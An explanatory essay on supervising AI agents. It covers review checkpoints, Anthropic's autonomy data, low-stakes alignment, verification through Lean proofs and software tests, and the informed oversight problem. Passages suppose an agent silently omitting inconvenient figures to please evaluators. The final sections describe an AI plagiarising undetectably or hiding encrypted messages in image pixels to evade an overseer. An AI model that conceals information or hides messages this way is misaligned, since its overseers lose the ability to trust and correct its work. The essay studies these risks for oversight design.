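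A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose that selling through retail chains is the right way into the Polish market 70% of the time, and that the owner asks a human consultant. Half of all consultants are able and have private evidence that is always right. The other half are mediocre, and their evidence is right 60% of the time. The consultants don't know which kind they are. If they all follow their evidence, 80% of their advice is right. But the able ones recommend retail chains 70% of the time and the mediocre ones only 54%. If the owner sees only the recommendation, "retail chains" raises her estimate of the chance that the consultant is able from 50% to 56%, and any other answer lowers it to 39%.

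A consultant who wants to seem able will therefore always recommend retail chains. The advice is then right only 70% of the time, and she learns nothing from it about the consultant's ability. If she also learns whether the advice was right, the consultant no longer has this temptation in this example, because a correct answer looks equally good whichever option it recommends. Prat's earlier version of the paper (2002) likewise found that transparency about actions and transparency about consequences can complement each other. But *Costly transparency (2012)* shows that when expectations about the right answer are strong enough, a principal who benefits from seeing the consequences does better without seeing the action too.

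In *Transparency is Surveillance*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen raises a related worry about making experts expose their reasons to outsiders who can't recognise good reasoning. None of this applies directly to an AI agent, which has no career to protect. But a developer who trained agents on how their steps looked to evaluators might create a similar pressure. An agent trained this way might open every source a competent analyst would, but omit an occasional figure that didn't fit without saying so.

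### One review at the end or several along the way

Suppose an analysis takes ten steps, each with an independent 5% chance of going wrong, and is sound only if all ten go right. The probability that it is sound is 0.95 to the power of 10, or about 60%, so an agent that gets 95% of its steps right delivers a defective analysis about 40% of the time.

If a reviewer always notices when something is wrong but can't tell which step caused it, the agent has to redo everything since the last checkpoint it passed each time its work is rejected. If each step independently has a 95% chance of being correct, a stretch of n steps passes with probability 0.95ⁿ and takes an average of n/0.95ⁿ steps of work to complete.

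| When the reviews take place | Steps worked | Steps wasted | Reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once, at the end | 16.7 | 6.7 | 1.7 |
| After steps 5 and 10 | 12.9 | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| After every second step | 11.1 | 1.1 | 5.5 |
| After every step | 10.5 | 0.5 | 10.5 |

A single checkpoint halfway removes more than half of the waste and requires about one extra review. Each further checkpoint saves less. If each step took a consultant a day at $500, reviewing only at the end would waste about $3,350. An agent's wasted steps may cost a few dollars in computing and add an hour or so of waiting, so the case for checkpoints is weaker with an agent than with a person. They mainly reduce how much the owner has to read, from 16.7 steps' worth of work to 12.9 with a halfway checkpoint, but she has to be available more often.

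She can also save work by giving better reasons for a rejection. If the reviewer at the end can point to the first faulty step and the agent restarts from there, the average waste falls from 6.7 steps to 2.9. That is as little waste as with the halfway checkpoint, and it takes only 1.5 reviews.

Checkpoints have less effect on the quality of approved work. If the careful reviewer, who rejects 60% of defective work and 10% of sound work, replaces the perfect one, 23% of approved analyses are defective with one review at the end. With a review after every step, 21% are. Checkpoints would improve quality more if the reviewer caught more mistakes in small pieces than in large ones, or if some mistakes were not visible in the finished pages.

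### Where to put the reviews

In the table, every step was equally risky and the reviews were evenly spaced. Luo and Ding (2026), in *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking*, asked where a limited number of reviews should go. In their model, an agent produces a piece of work in T stages and knows only part of what the person wants. The person reviews the work so far at K of those stages, s₁ < s₂ < … < s_K, and the agent revises it after each review. The best schedule minimises the total loss:

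J = expected sum of squared errors over all T stages + c(s₁) + … + c(s_K)

Luo and Ding assume that the agent drifts further from what the person wants the longer it works without a review. The error at a stage is the distance between what the agent made and what the person wanted there. A review cuts the error at each stage since the last review to a fixed fraction κ of what it would have been, and the drift starts again from zero. The cost of a review at stage s, written c(s), is higher at later stages because there is more to read.

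Under these assumptions, the gaps between reviews should never get shorter as the work goes on, though this rule doesn't cover the final stretch after the last review. If reviews take no resources, the best gaps are nearly equal, because errors accumulate disproportionately in a long gap. If later reviews take more resources, it is better to hold reviews earlier, and if the increase is steep enough, they should all come in the first K stages.

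Luo and Ding also give a simple version in which the expected squared error grows by 1 with each stage since the last review. In one example with ten stages and three reviews, revision removes 80% of the error (κ = 0.2) and each stage the reviewer has to read adds 0.4 to the loss. The best schedule is to review after stages 1, 4 and 9, for a total loss of 11. Reviews after stages 2, 5 and 8 give 12, and reviews after 7, 8 and 9 give 16.6. The loss is 55 with no review and 15 with a single review at the end, so one final review achieves about nine tenths of the reduction that the best three do, as long as revision fixes the problems. Early review matters most when the work is hard to repair. If revision removes only 30% of the error and each stage read adds 1.3, a final review reduces the loss only from 55 to 51.5, while the best three reviews, after stages 1, 3 and 6, reduce it to 30.

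Luo and Ding also ran two experiments in which language models did the work, reviewed it and judged the results. In one, agents wrote the related-work sections of 40 research papers. The sections scored 3.9 out of 10 without review and between 4.9 and 5.1 under all five review schedules, too close to rank the schedules. In the other, agents built ten web pages. The pages scored 4.4 without review, 7.7 with reviews after stages 1, 3 and 6, and 6.6 with reviews after stages 7, 8 and 9. The experiments are good evidence that review helps, but a weak test of the rule, because four of the five schedules obey it, including the one labelled "uniform", whose gaps are 2, 3 and 3. None of the schedules had only a final review.

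### What experienced users do

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes how people supervise Claude Code, its coding agent. By default, Claude Code asks before it runs a command or changes a file, but Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says that people tire of this and stop paying close attention. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share is over 40%. Experienced users also interrupt Claude more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work from when Claude starts until it stops), compared with 5% for new users.

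Anthropic thinks the two trends fit together because someone who approves every step rarely needs to interrupt, while someone who lets the agent work on its own interrupts when it goes wrong. People most often interrupted to correct Claude or give it missing technical context (32% of interruptions). Another 17% of interruptions happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

Anthropic mentions several other possible explanations. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more input, and some people may change the default settings once they find them. The data also covers only accounts opened since September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions within those few months is a heavy user who may have worked differently from the start. The 9% interruption rate doesn't show whether anyone was watching the other 91% of turns. The median turn takes 45 seconds and is easy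 to watch, but in January 2026 the longest 0.1% took over 45 minutes, and a person who starts one of those has probably gone to do something else.

Claude also stops on its own. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. In 35% of cases, it stopped to offer a choice between approaches. Luo and Ding's model doesn't include reviews that the agent requests when it is unsure. Such requests only help when the agent has doubts, so an agent that mistakes a 2019 figure for a current one would not ask about it. Anthropic also warns that Claude may not stop at the right moments.

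Anthropic concludes that rules shouldn't require a person to approve every action, and should look at whether people can monitor and intervene. Anthropic sells the product, so it has an interest in this conclusion. The study shows convincingly that many people give up step-by-step approval. It doesn't compare the quality of work under the two styles, so it is less clear whether giving up approval makes their work better or worse.

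### Plans, milestones and audits

Most real arrangements fall between watching all the work and seeing only the result. *Organizational control and project performance* notes that researchers often find organisations combining several kinds of control, and that relying too heavily on results has led people to game the measures and misreport their performance.

The mixture that wastes the least work is often to approve a plan first. Before starting, the agent sends the owner a page listing the competitors it will cover, the sources it will use and the decision it thinks the analysis is for. This works well when the biggest risk is that the agent has misunderstood the task. Suppose the first of the ten steps is working out what the owner wants, and it goes wrong 30% of the time, while the other nine go wrong 1.7% of the time each. About 60% of finished pieces are still sound. If she reviews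 only at the end, the agent again wastes 6.7 steps on average. If she also checks the first step, it wastes about 1.9, compared with 3.1 if she puts the extra check halfway. Approving a plan gives her little evidence about whether the agent will follow it.

Milestones are checkpoints set where there is something worth checking. For the market analysis, a good one would come after the agent collects its data and before it builds a forecast on them. The owner could check five figures against their sources in ten minutes and catch the 2019 market size figure before thirty pages depend on it.

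With an audit after delivery, the owner uses the work first and examines how the agent did it later, if at all. Holmstrom's model supports limiting audits to jobs with bad results or to jobs chosen at random. If an inspection shows exactly what the agent did and the penalty can be very high, even a tiny chance of inspection is enough to keep a worker honest. This deterrence probably doesn't work on an AI agent, because it has no wages to lose, but an audit can still show the owner what to fix before the next job.

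### When late correction is enough

An audit comes too late to prevent the first mistake, but this matters only if that mistake is serious. In *Low-stakes alignment*, Christiano (2021) considered the case where no single decision matters much, because he wanted a special case of AI alignment in which researchers could clearly evaluate proposed solutions. The personal notes *low vs high stakes alignment* define the setting more formally as one in which a developer keeps retraining the model on what has happened up to about a month ago, and any one action can do only limited harm.

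In that setting, late correction is enough. If one bad decision does at most ε of harm, and people find and fix a recurring fault within N decisions, the fault does at most N × ε of harm. Say the owner's agent writes 100 product listings a day, a bad listing costs her at most $5 in refunds, and she audits the listings once a week. A fault that suddenly spoils every listing will cost her at most $3,500 before she catches it. She may well prefer that to reading 700 listings a week before they go online.

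The limit fails if a single action can do great harm. One false safety claim that costs $10,000 is worse than the whole bad week. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of its agents' actions through the programming interface were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If those actions were spread evenly, a job with 500 actions would include four of them. A principal could approve those four in advance and judge everything else from the finished work. In the market analysis, the agent would draft emails to the Polish distributors, and the owner would read them before they were sent. This approach requires some part of the system to reliably recognise which actions can't be undone.

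The limit also fails if nobody notices the fault, because N can then keep growing. Christiano warns that even when every decision is low-stakes, things can deteriorate "in a thousand tiny pieces each of which humans cannot understand". If the agent made every sales forecast a few per cent too optimistic, no single analysis would look wrong, and the owner might enter ten countries before she compared the forecasts with her actual sales.

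## When checking is easier than doing the work

Output review depends on work being easier to judge than to produce. If the owner of the bicycle-light company had to build her own sales forecast to find out whether the agent's was too optimistic, delegating it would have saved her no work. How far this condition holds varies greatly from task to task.

A completed Sudoku is close to the best case for checking finished work. The solver has to fill a nine-by-nine grid so that every row, column and three-by-three box contains each digit from 1 to 9, and a hard puzzle can take an hour. The checker only has to check those 27 groups and make sure the printed clues are unchanged, which takes two or three minutes. She doesn't need to know how to solve a Sudoku, or whether the solver was skilled or lucky.

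Computer scientists study the gap between checking an answer and finding one by comparing two classes of problems. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve quickly, meaning in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" has evidence that a computer can check quickly in the same sense. Most researchers believe that P is smaller than NP, which would mean that some answers are much easier to check than to find, but nobody has proved it.

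Often one answer is easy to check but its opposite isn't. The owner can add up the distances to confirm that the agent's delivery route past her forty customers is under 500 kilometres, but that won't confirm a claim that no shorter route exists. A link to a shop page is enough to confirm that a Polish competitor sells a light for under 40 złoty, but a report that no competitor does might only mean that the agent didn't search thoroughly.

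A quick check also has to test the right thing. Every row, column and box in a correct Sudoku adds up to 45, so a hurried checker might check only the sums. But a grid with a 5 in every cell would pass all 27 of those checks, even though it breaks the rule against repeating digits.

### When quality shows

Economists have sorted goods by when buyers can judge them. *Information and Consumer Behavior* (Nelson, 1970) separated qualities that people can discover before buying, such as the style of a dress, from those they discover only in use, such as the taste of tinned tuna. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added credence qualities, which buyers can't judge even after normal use. One of its examples is the removal of an appendix, which is worth having only if the appendix is diseased. The patient feels the same afterwards either way.

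A single market analysis can have all of these.

| Quality of the analysis | When the owner can judge it |
|---|---|
| The forecast's arithmetic is correct | When she reads it |
| The distributor it recommends pays on time | Some months after the launch |
| The price it recommends is the most profitable one | Probably never, since she sees sales at only one price |

The owner has to approve the analysis before she uses it, so only qualities in the top row can directly affect her verdict. The boundaries between the rows depend partly on money, though. A pathologist can examine the appendix, and the owner could try two prices in two regions. Somebody could usually check a credence quality, but at a cost the buyer won't pay.

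Darby and Karni were especially interested in sellers who both diagnose a problem and fix it. A mechanic who says a car needs a new gearbox also earns money by fitting it, and a driver who gets back a working car can't tell whether the old gearbox was fine. An agent that recommends a second round of research and then carries it out is in a similar position, except that the company selling the agent earns the money.

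### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

Even when all the evidence is available, people may disagree about what would count as good work. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) place research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy, an idea they take from the AI researcher Jan Leike. A crisp task, such as proving a mathematical result, has clear criteria for success, on which experts reliably agree. A fuzzy task, such as deciding what a research paper's findings imply, has no clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about it.

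This distinction differs from the economists'. A forecast of next year's sales in Poland has a fairly crisp criterion, the number of lights sold, but the owner has to decide before that number is known. Whether the summary is clear enough for her bank is a fuzzy question, but she can answer it in five minutes.

Fuzzy work can be easy to review. Bowkis and colleagues note that people find it hard to specify what makes something a picture of a bus, yet they recognise one easily. Review is less reliable for tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong, which they call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks. Nineteenth-century physicists, for example, widely accepted that light travelled through an invisible medium, the aether, despite the lack of evidence for it. If a reviewer had asked several of them to approve a paper about the aether, they would have agreed without warning of the mistake.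 Physicists eventually corrected it because they could run experiments and try again, but this works less well in fields such as psychology, where hypotheses are harder to test. An owner who enters the Polish market once has very little chance to learn from repeated attempts.

Crisp work can also contain fuzzy decisions that are easy to miss. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of AI agents that attack another AI system to find its weaknesses. An attack either works or it doesn't, but the agents must also decide which behaviours to look for and how to interpret what they see. In the market analysis, the arithmetic is crisp, but the decision to estimate Polish demand from Czech sales rather than German ones is fuzzy, and it probably affects the forecast more than any arithmetic error would.

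### The best case is a formal proof

Formal proof gives mathematicians the strongest available form of output review. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, usually by computer, down to the rules of logic and the foundations of mathematics. In Lean, a small program called the kernel does the checking. If the kernel is correct and accepts a proof, the theorem follows from the axioms, regardless of how the proof was found.

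Until recently, people had to write formal proofs by hand. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 work-years and came to some 500,000 lines. In 2026, Anthropic's AI generated 13 million lines for Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Checking a formal proof was always easy compared with discovering the mathematics, and AI has now made it easy to put a proof into a form that a computer can check.

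On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. It states that all the function's zeros, apart from some well-understood "trivial" ones, lie on a single line in the complex plane. Alpöge released the proof as 175,187 files containing about 17 million lines of Lean, without an ordinary paper. Someone reading a line a second for eight hours a day would need about 590 days to get through them, but the Lean community certified the proof the day after its release.

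The mathematician Kevin Buzzard had by chance published a guide to this kind of check eight days earlier, in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). His four questions are whether the Lean version of the theorem means what mathematicians intend, whether the files compile, whether they really establish that version, and whether a bug in the kernel could have let a false proof through. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answers all four questions.

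The statement came from Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) described the work that produced it some 20 months before the proof appeared, so nobody could have tailored the statement to the proof. Dozens of people then compiled the code. Two separate tools confirmed that the theorem Alpöge had proved was exactly the one in Mathlib.

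Finally, several kernels written by different people in different programming languages accepted the proof. Any one kernel could have a bug, and Buzzard notes that Lean has already had one that affected its soundness. Two of the checkers come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false proof. The volunteers ran these checks on an inert export of the proof, so that any malicious code in the original files couldn't interfere.

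In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) reports a separate check on the University of Waterloo's computers, which gave the same result. He found that the theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms, and an independent kernel checked all 1,484,729 declarations behind them without an error. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted a rewritten proof of about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length. Its theorem statements are identical to the originals, and six kernels accepted it in a run of about five hours.

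### What people still have to check

A kernel can't check whether the formal statement is the one people had in mind. Buzzard illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. He writes a two-line version in Lean that looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0 and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

People would notice that mistake quickly, because nobody can prove a false statement. A mistake in the other direction is more dangerous. If the author added a condition that no numbers satisfy, the theorem would apply to nothing. The kernel would accept a very short proof of it, and the file might still have "Fermat's Last Theorem" at the top.

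For the Riemann hypothesis, experts had to read a short statement and the definitions behind it. Other statements take much more reading. When Buzzard wrote, a formal version of the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry, relied on more than 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib. The company Axiom had announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library. Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked the hardest of those definitions carefully. He thought the best evidence that the statement is right was that Axiom's system had proved it.

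Lean doesn't check whether a proof explains why a result is true. Maier (2026) reported in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that nobody, including Alpöge, could yet explain the argument from end to end, and that a prose version drafted with Claude ran to more than 250,000 pages. Rubinstein's guide, a 265-page working draft, reduces the hypothesis to thirteen others that it doesn't prove. A principal can now be almost certain that the Riemann hypothesis is true, but will have to wait to learn why.

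### When only part of the work has been formalised

According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), OpenAI released papers on 6 October 2026 reporting progress by an internal AI model on 372 mathematical problems. The next day, the company withdrew three of the papers because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on.

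About 45% of the 722 papers came with Lean code, which left roughly 400 for people to check by reading. The three withdrawn papers were all among those 400. OpenAI itself warned that "some of the unformalized results could have issues", in a notice quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a selection of the results. Three withdrawals in a day are little evidence of how many errors remain, since hardly anyone could have read more than a few of the papers by then.

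Including Lean code didn't guarantee that a paper's main result had been checked either. Buzzard counts 290 results with Lean code, and for about 38 (13%), the code doesn't even state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the code proves only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code proved more than that, but someone who saw the word "Lean" next to the title could easily assume that a computer had checked the headline result.

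People can also check AI mathematics the traditional way, by understanding it. Khanna, Putterman and Song (2026), in *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*, solved a problem that had been open for decades. A minimum spanning tree connects every point in a network with the smallest total length of links, such as the least cable that joins all the towns in a region. Their method for finding one does not rely on chance, and its running time grows only in proportion to the size of the network. According to Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, they wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI". Their own part was to verify, simplify and clarify them.

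A fast way to check an answer can arrive decades before an equally fast way to find one. In 1992, Dixon, Rauch and Tarjan published a method for confirming in linear time that a given tree is a minimum spanning tree of a network. No known method could find such a tree in linear time without random choices until 2026. For this problem, the time needed to find an answer now grows with the size of the network at about the same rate as the time needed to check one.

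### Software tests are partial checks

A program usually has no formal statement of everything it should do. Developers instead write tests that run the program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the right answers. These tests take little effort to run and can be repeated, but they cover only the cases their authors thought of. A shop's checkout might pass every test with Polish addresses but fail when a customer's name contains an apostrophe.

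In a March 2026 study, METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, measured how much such tests leave out. It used SWE-bench Verified, which uses automated tests to grade AI solutions to 500 real problems from open-source software projects. METR recruited four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, from three of these projects. They reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests (proposed changes), 265 of which had passed the tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each change.

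As a control, METR mixed in 47 changes written by people, all of which the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them this time. So even experienced reviewers who knew the software well disagreed with about a third of the earlier decisions. Many of the disagreements were small, since on average the maintainers rated these changes about 90% of the way to being acceptable.

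METR allowed for this by treating 68% as the top of the scale, so a model whose changes the maintainers accepted 34% of the time would score 50%. With this adjustment, the models still scored about 24 percentage points lower than they had on the automated tests, compared with about 35 points lower without it. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests. Some of the rejected changes had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, but others broke other parts of the software or didn't fix the original problem.

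Failing the tests was much better evidence than passing them. The maintainers also looked at 31 AI changes that had failed, covering 27 problems, and found that the tests had wrongly rejected a good change on only one problem. A principal could therefore use tests like these to discard bad work automatically and spend human time on what passes.

The maintainers' task wasn't entirely realistic. They worked without their usual automatic checks, and the AI systems got one attempt each, whereas a human contributor would usually revise after comments. METR doesn't claim that the systems couldn't write acceptable changes. The models are also old now. The newest was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025.

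Newer benchmarks are designed to measure acceptability directly. FrontierCode 2.0, which the coding company Cognition launched in October 2026, grades AI-written changes on whether a project's maintainer would merge them. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% in November, the best result in Anthropic's comparison. The tasks differ from METR's, so the two sets of scores don't show a trend, but the best models still produce a lot of code that maintainers would not merge.

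### The replication dilemma

Most office work has no kernel or set of tests to check it. Relins and Birks (2026) argue in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* that human review of AI output is an incoherent safeguard for much of this work. They write about British policing, where forces are considering AI for tasks such as summarising evidence and drafting reports.

They begin with older AI tools that had one narrow job, such as giving an officer a score for how likely someone is to reoffend. The officer doesn't check the calculation but adds what the tool couldn't know and decides whether the score makes sense in context. General-purpose AI instead writes the whole analysis that the officer would have written. To find an error in it, they argue, a reviewer must either already know the correct analysis, in which case the AI wasn't needed, or work it out independently,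 which repeats the work. The organisation therefore can't both save time and have real oversight.

The argument depends on the claim that finding an error requires knowing the right answer. This is false for a Sudoku, where a checker only needs to spot two 7s in the same row. Relins and Birks have less clear-cut work in mind, so a task from their own field would be a fairer test of the claim.

Suppose an AI summarises a 600-page case file in 50 factual statements, each with a page reference. An officer would need ten hours to read the file, but only twenty minutes to look up ten statements chosen at random. If ten of the 50 are wrong, the officer has about a 92% chance of finding at least one error, and can then reject the whole summary without knowing what a correct one would look like. If only one is wrong, the chance is 20%. As with the product listings, a random sample can easily miss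 a single decisive mistake, so the officer should also look up the statements that matter most, such as the one that places the suspect at the scene.

Showing that an output is wrong can be even easier. If the summary puts the suspect in Leeds at nine o'clock and the custody record puts him in a cell in Hull, a reviewer can tell that something is wrong without knowing what he was really doing. The same is true of much longer arguments. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, notes that on the day of Alpöge's release another mathematician posted a 940-page human-written draft proof of the same hypothesis. Within hours, readers using AI models had reported problems in it, without needing a correct proof of their own.

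But errors that are easy to confirm may be very hard to find. In 1769 Euler conjectured, among other things, that four positive fifth powers never add up to another fifth power. Lander and Parkin found a counterexample by computer in 1966:

27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵

A mathematical result that nobody had found in nearly two centuries can take only a minute to confirm with a calculator. Contradictions in an AI's work can also be hard to find and easy to confirm, so a person who looks for them and finds none has learned something only if the search would probably have turned one up. The person might also have an AI reviewer do the searching, and then they can confirm by hand whatever it reports.

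A reviewer can use independent evidence to test a conclusion without following the reasoning behind it. The officer could compare the summary's timeline with phone records, and the owner could compare the forecast with the sales of a Polish shop she already supplies. This works only if the evidence could contradict the conclusion. Aaronson reports that on 23 November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of Valiant's conjecture, an algebraic relative of the claim that P is smaller than NP. Their agreement gives someone who can't read either proof little reason to trust them, because researchers had long expected the conjecture to be true, and a faulty proof would very likely have reached the same conclusion.

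All three methods work for checking what the summary contains, but they are much worse at catching what it leaves out, such as a witness who contradicts the rest. Relins and Birks seem to be right about omissions. To be confident that the summary omits nothing important, the officer more or less has to read the file. If reading the file takes ten hours and writing the summary would take another two, fully checking a summary instead of writing one saves at most two of the twelve hours.

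The dilemma is therefore more serious when the work is mostly reading and weighing a mass of material, because a thorough reviewer has to repeat most of it. It is less serious when the work is mostly searching for an idea that works, because the reviewer can skip the dead ends. The spanning-tree paper is a direct counterexample to the claim that a person who can verify the work didn't need the AI, because its authors could verify a solution that nobody had found in decades of trying.

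Repeating the work can be useful, because two separate analyses can expose mistakes that neither author would notice alone. But it doesn't save time, and police forces normally buy the system to save time.

A police force could reserve full checks for important cases, but Relins and Birks argue that nobody knows in advance which these are. A routine incident summary may later be what a supervisor reads when deciding whether a child is at risk. This is a good objection to sorting documents only once, when the AI writes them, but it is weaker if the force requires a new check whenever someone wants to use an old summary for a more serious decision. Relins and Birks themselves recommend that police stop using general-purpose AI operationally until there are methods for evaluating it on specific policing tasks.

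### How a novice can judge an expert

Sometimes the reviewer can't check even a sample, because they lack the expertise to judge any of the statements. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a novice could reasonably choose between two experts who disagree. He listed five sources of evidence: the arguments the two experts give, whether other experts agree with them, what qualified people say about the two experts' competence, the two experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

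Novices have difficulty using arguments directly, but Goldman suggests they can still notice when one expert answers the other's objections and the other has no reply. He warns that a quick, polished performance is a poor guide, since skilled debaters and coached witnesses can seem better informed than they are. An AI can easily produce a confident reply, so fluency is presumably an even worse guide to the quality of its work. An owner could still commission analyses from two different agents, show each the other's work, and look at which points they fail to answer.

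Goldman considers a case in which one expert believes a claim and a second believes whatever the first does. The second would agree whether the claim was true or false, so that agreement gives a novice no new evidence. It would count only if the second expert were more likely to agree with a true claim than with a false one. Likewise, approving an AI's output is informative only if the reviewer is more likely to approve good work than bad. If the reviewer is a copy of the same AI model and reads the same sources, its agreement may add almost no evidence.

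Track records seem the most useful of the five, but a novice has to be able to tell when the expert was right. Goldman answers that a novice who can't check a claim at one time may be able to check it at another. Few people can work out when the next solar eclipse will happen, but anyone in the right place on the right day can see whether an astronomer's prediction was correct. A novice who sees enough such predictions come true has good reason to believe that the astronomer knows things the novice doesn't.

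An owner can arrange for this on a small scale by asking the agent to include some predictions that she can check soon, such as what three Polish chains will charge for a rival's light next month, and placing only a trial order while she waits. If the predictions are badly wrong, she finds out before committing to a larger order. If they are right, she has reason to trust the agent about next month's prices, but less reason to trust its view of the market in ten years.

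## What the finished work does not show

A novice who can't judge an analysis can hire an expert to judge it. But some facts about a job don't show in the finished work, and an expert examining that work can't detect them any better than the novice can.

Suppose the bicycle-light company holds a prize draw with 2,000 entrants, and the owner asks her agent to pick the winner at random. The agent returns a name, Anna Nowak. The owner can't tell from the name whether the agent drew it at random or chose it because Nowak's form was the easiest to read.

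### One output, two processes

If a proper and an improper process can produce the same output, no reviewer, however skilled, can tell from that output which process was used. The reviewer's verdict depends on the output and on what the reviewer already knew, and both are the same either way.

The output can still be evidence of which process produced it if one process was more likely to do so. As with approvals, the likelihood ratio measures how strong that evidence is. A fair draw picks Nowak with probability 1 in 2,000. If the owner has no idea whom a careless agent would favour, her estimate of the probability that a careless agent picks Nowak is also 1 in 2,000, so the ratio is 1 and she learns nothing. But if she knows that careless agents take the first name on the list half the time, and the winner is the first name, the odds that the draw was fair fall by a factor of about 1,000.

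Suppose an improper process produces something that a proper process never would 10% of the time, and otherwise produces exactly what a proper process does. Then no reviewer who sees only the finished work, however skilled, can have a detection rate more than 10 percentage points above their false rejection rate. If the improper process never produces anything distinctive, the two rates must be equal, and the reviewer can do no better than chance at telling the processes apart.

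Several outputs together may reveal a problem that a single output doesn't. If the agent always picks the winner from the company's 100 biggest customers, who make up 5% of the entrants, the result of one draw won't look suspicious. But fair draws would produce three such winners in a row only once in 8,000 times.

The information missing from a finished output matters only when the principal cares about something beyond the output itself, such as whether a draw was fair, whether a picture is original, or what the agent did to other people while producing it. Often the principal does not, as with a completed Sudoku or a formal proof.

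### The informed oversight problem

In 2016 Paul Christiano described a version of this problem for people who train AI by rewarding its outputs, and called it the informed oversight problem. One of his examples was plagiarism by an AI that has to paint an original picture and has access to a huge library of existing ones. The AI could take an obscure picture from the library and alter it a little. The overseer may know far more about painting, but they can't tell that the result is a copy unless they happen to know the source picture, whereas the AI has that information because it did the copying.

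*Informed oversight*, an article on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, explains that being smarter than the worker isn't enough to oversee it, because the worker, while choosing its output, may have thoughts that the overseer doesn't.

A worker might solve a Sudoku that has many solutions and hand over only part of the grid. The overseer wants to know whether that part belongs to a full solution. A partial grid can obey every rule and still be a dead end, with no way to complete it. If a row has 1 to 8 in its first eight cells and there is a 9 lower down in the last column, no digit repeats, but nothing can go in the row's last cell. That dead end is obvious, and a computer would quickly find any other in a nine-by-nine grid, but the search could be infeasible in a much larger one. The overseer's own solutions don't help, since most of them won't match the worker's part.

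Another example uses a hash function, which turns any input into a string of fixed length. A computer can run SHA-256, a widely used hash function, in almost no time, but nobody knows a practical way to work back from the string to an input. The principal wants a string that comes from an input beginning with 111. The worker picks such an input, hashes it and returns the result, which looks exactly like a random string.

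In the last example, the principal wants a picture of a cat with no hidden message in it. A worker could hide one by changing the last binary digit of each colour value in each pixel, and nobody would see the difference. A picture of a million pixels has three million of these digits, enough to store a short novel. If the worker encrypts the message first, the digits look like ordinary noise. An overseer who can't tell pictures with hidden messages from clean ones has to give both the same score, and so either rewards the pictures with messages or fails to reward the clean ones.

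### Some properties have a certificate

A comment at the end of the Arbital article points out that these cases differ in whether the worker can provide a short certificate, meaning evidence that the principal can check quickly. The worker with the partial Sudoku can hand over the rest of its grid, and the worker with the string can hand over the input. The worker with the clean picture has nothing similar to hand over.

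| What the principal wants | What would prove it | What would disprove it |
|---|---|---|
| A partial Sudoku that belongs to a full solution | The full solution | In general, a long search |
| A string made from a certain kind of input | The input | Trying every possible input |
| A picture with no hidden message | Nothing short | The message and the way to read it |
| An original picture | Nothing short | The picture it copies |

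Arbital also reverses the hash example, so that the principal wants a string that is not the hash of any short input beginning with 111. The worker is meant to generate a random string, but it can't prove that it did. If "short" means at most 40 binary digits after the 111, a fast computer can try all of the roughly two trillion inputs. If it means at most 100 digits, trying them all at a trillion a second would take about 80 billion years.

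In ordinary work, an agent can usually prove what it did but can seldom prove that it didn't do something. No link can prove that it opened no confidential files, contacted nobody, or tried only one forecast before writing up the result.

When there is no certificate, short evidence of a defect may still exist, but perhaps only the worker has it, and the worker has no reason to share it. The Arbital comment therefore raises the question of how an overseer can obtain the arguments against a piece of work, and notes that realistic cases will have many arguments on both sides.

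One reply is that a small chance of detection may be enough. Saunders, in *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*, proposed a way to deter forbidden actions that are hard to recognise from the action alone. For the plagiarised picture, the overseer might compare the AI's painting with one picture chosen at random from the library's million, which would expose a copy one time in a million. If the AI gains 1 point of reward by copying and loses two million points when exposed, copying loses it one point on average.

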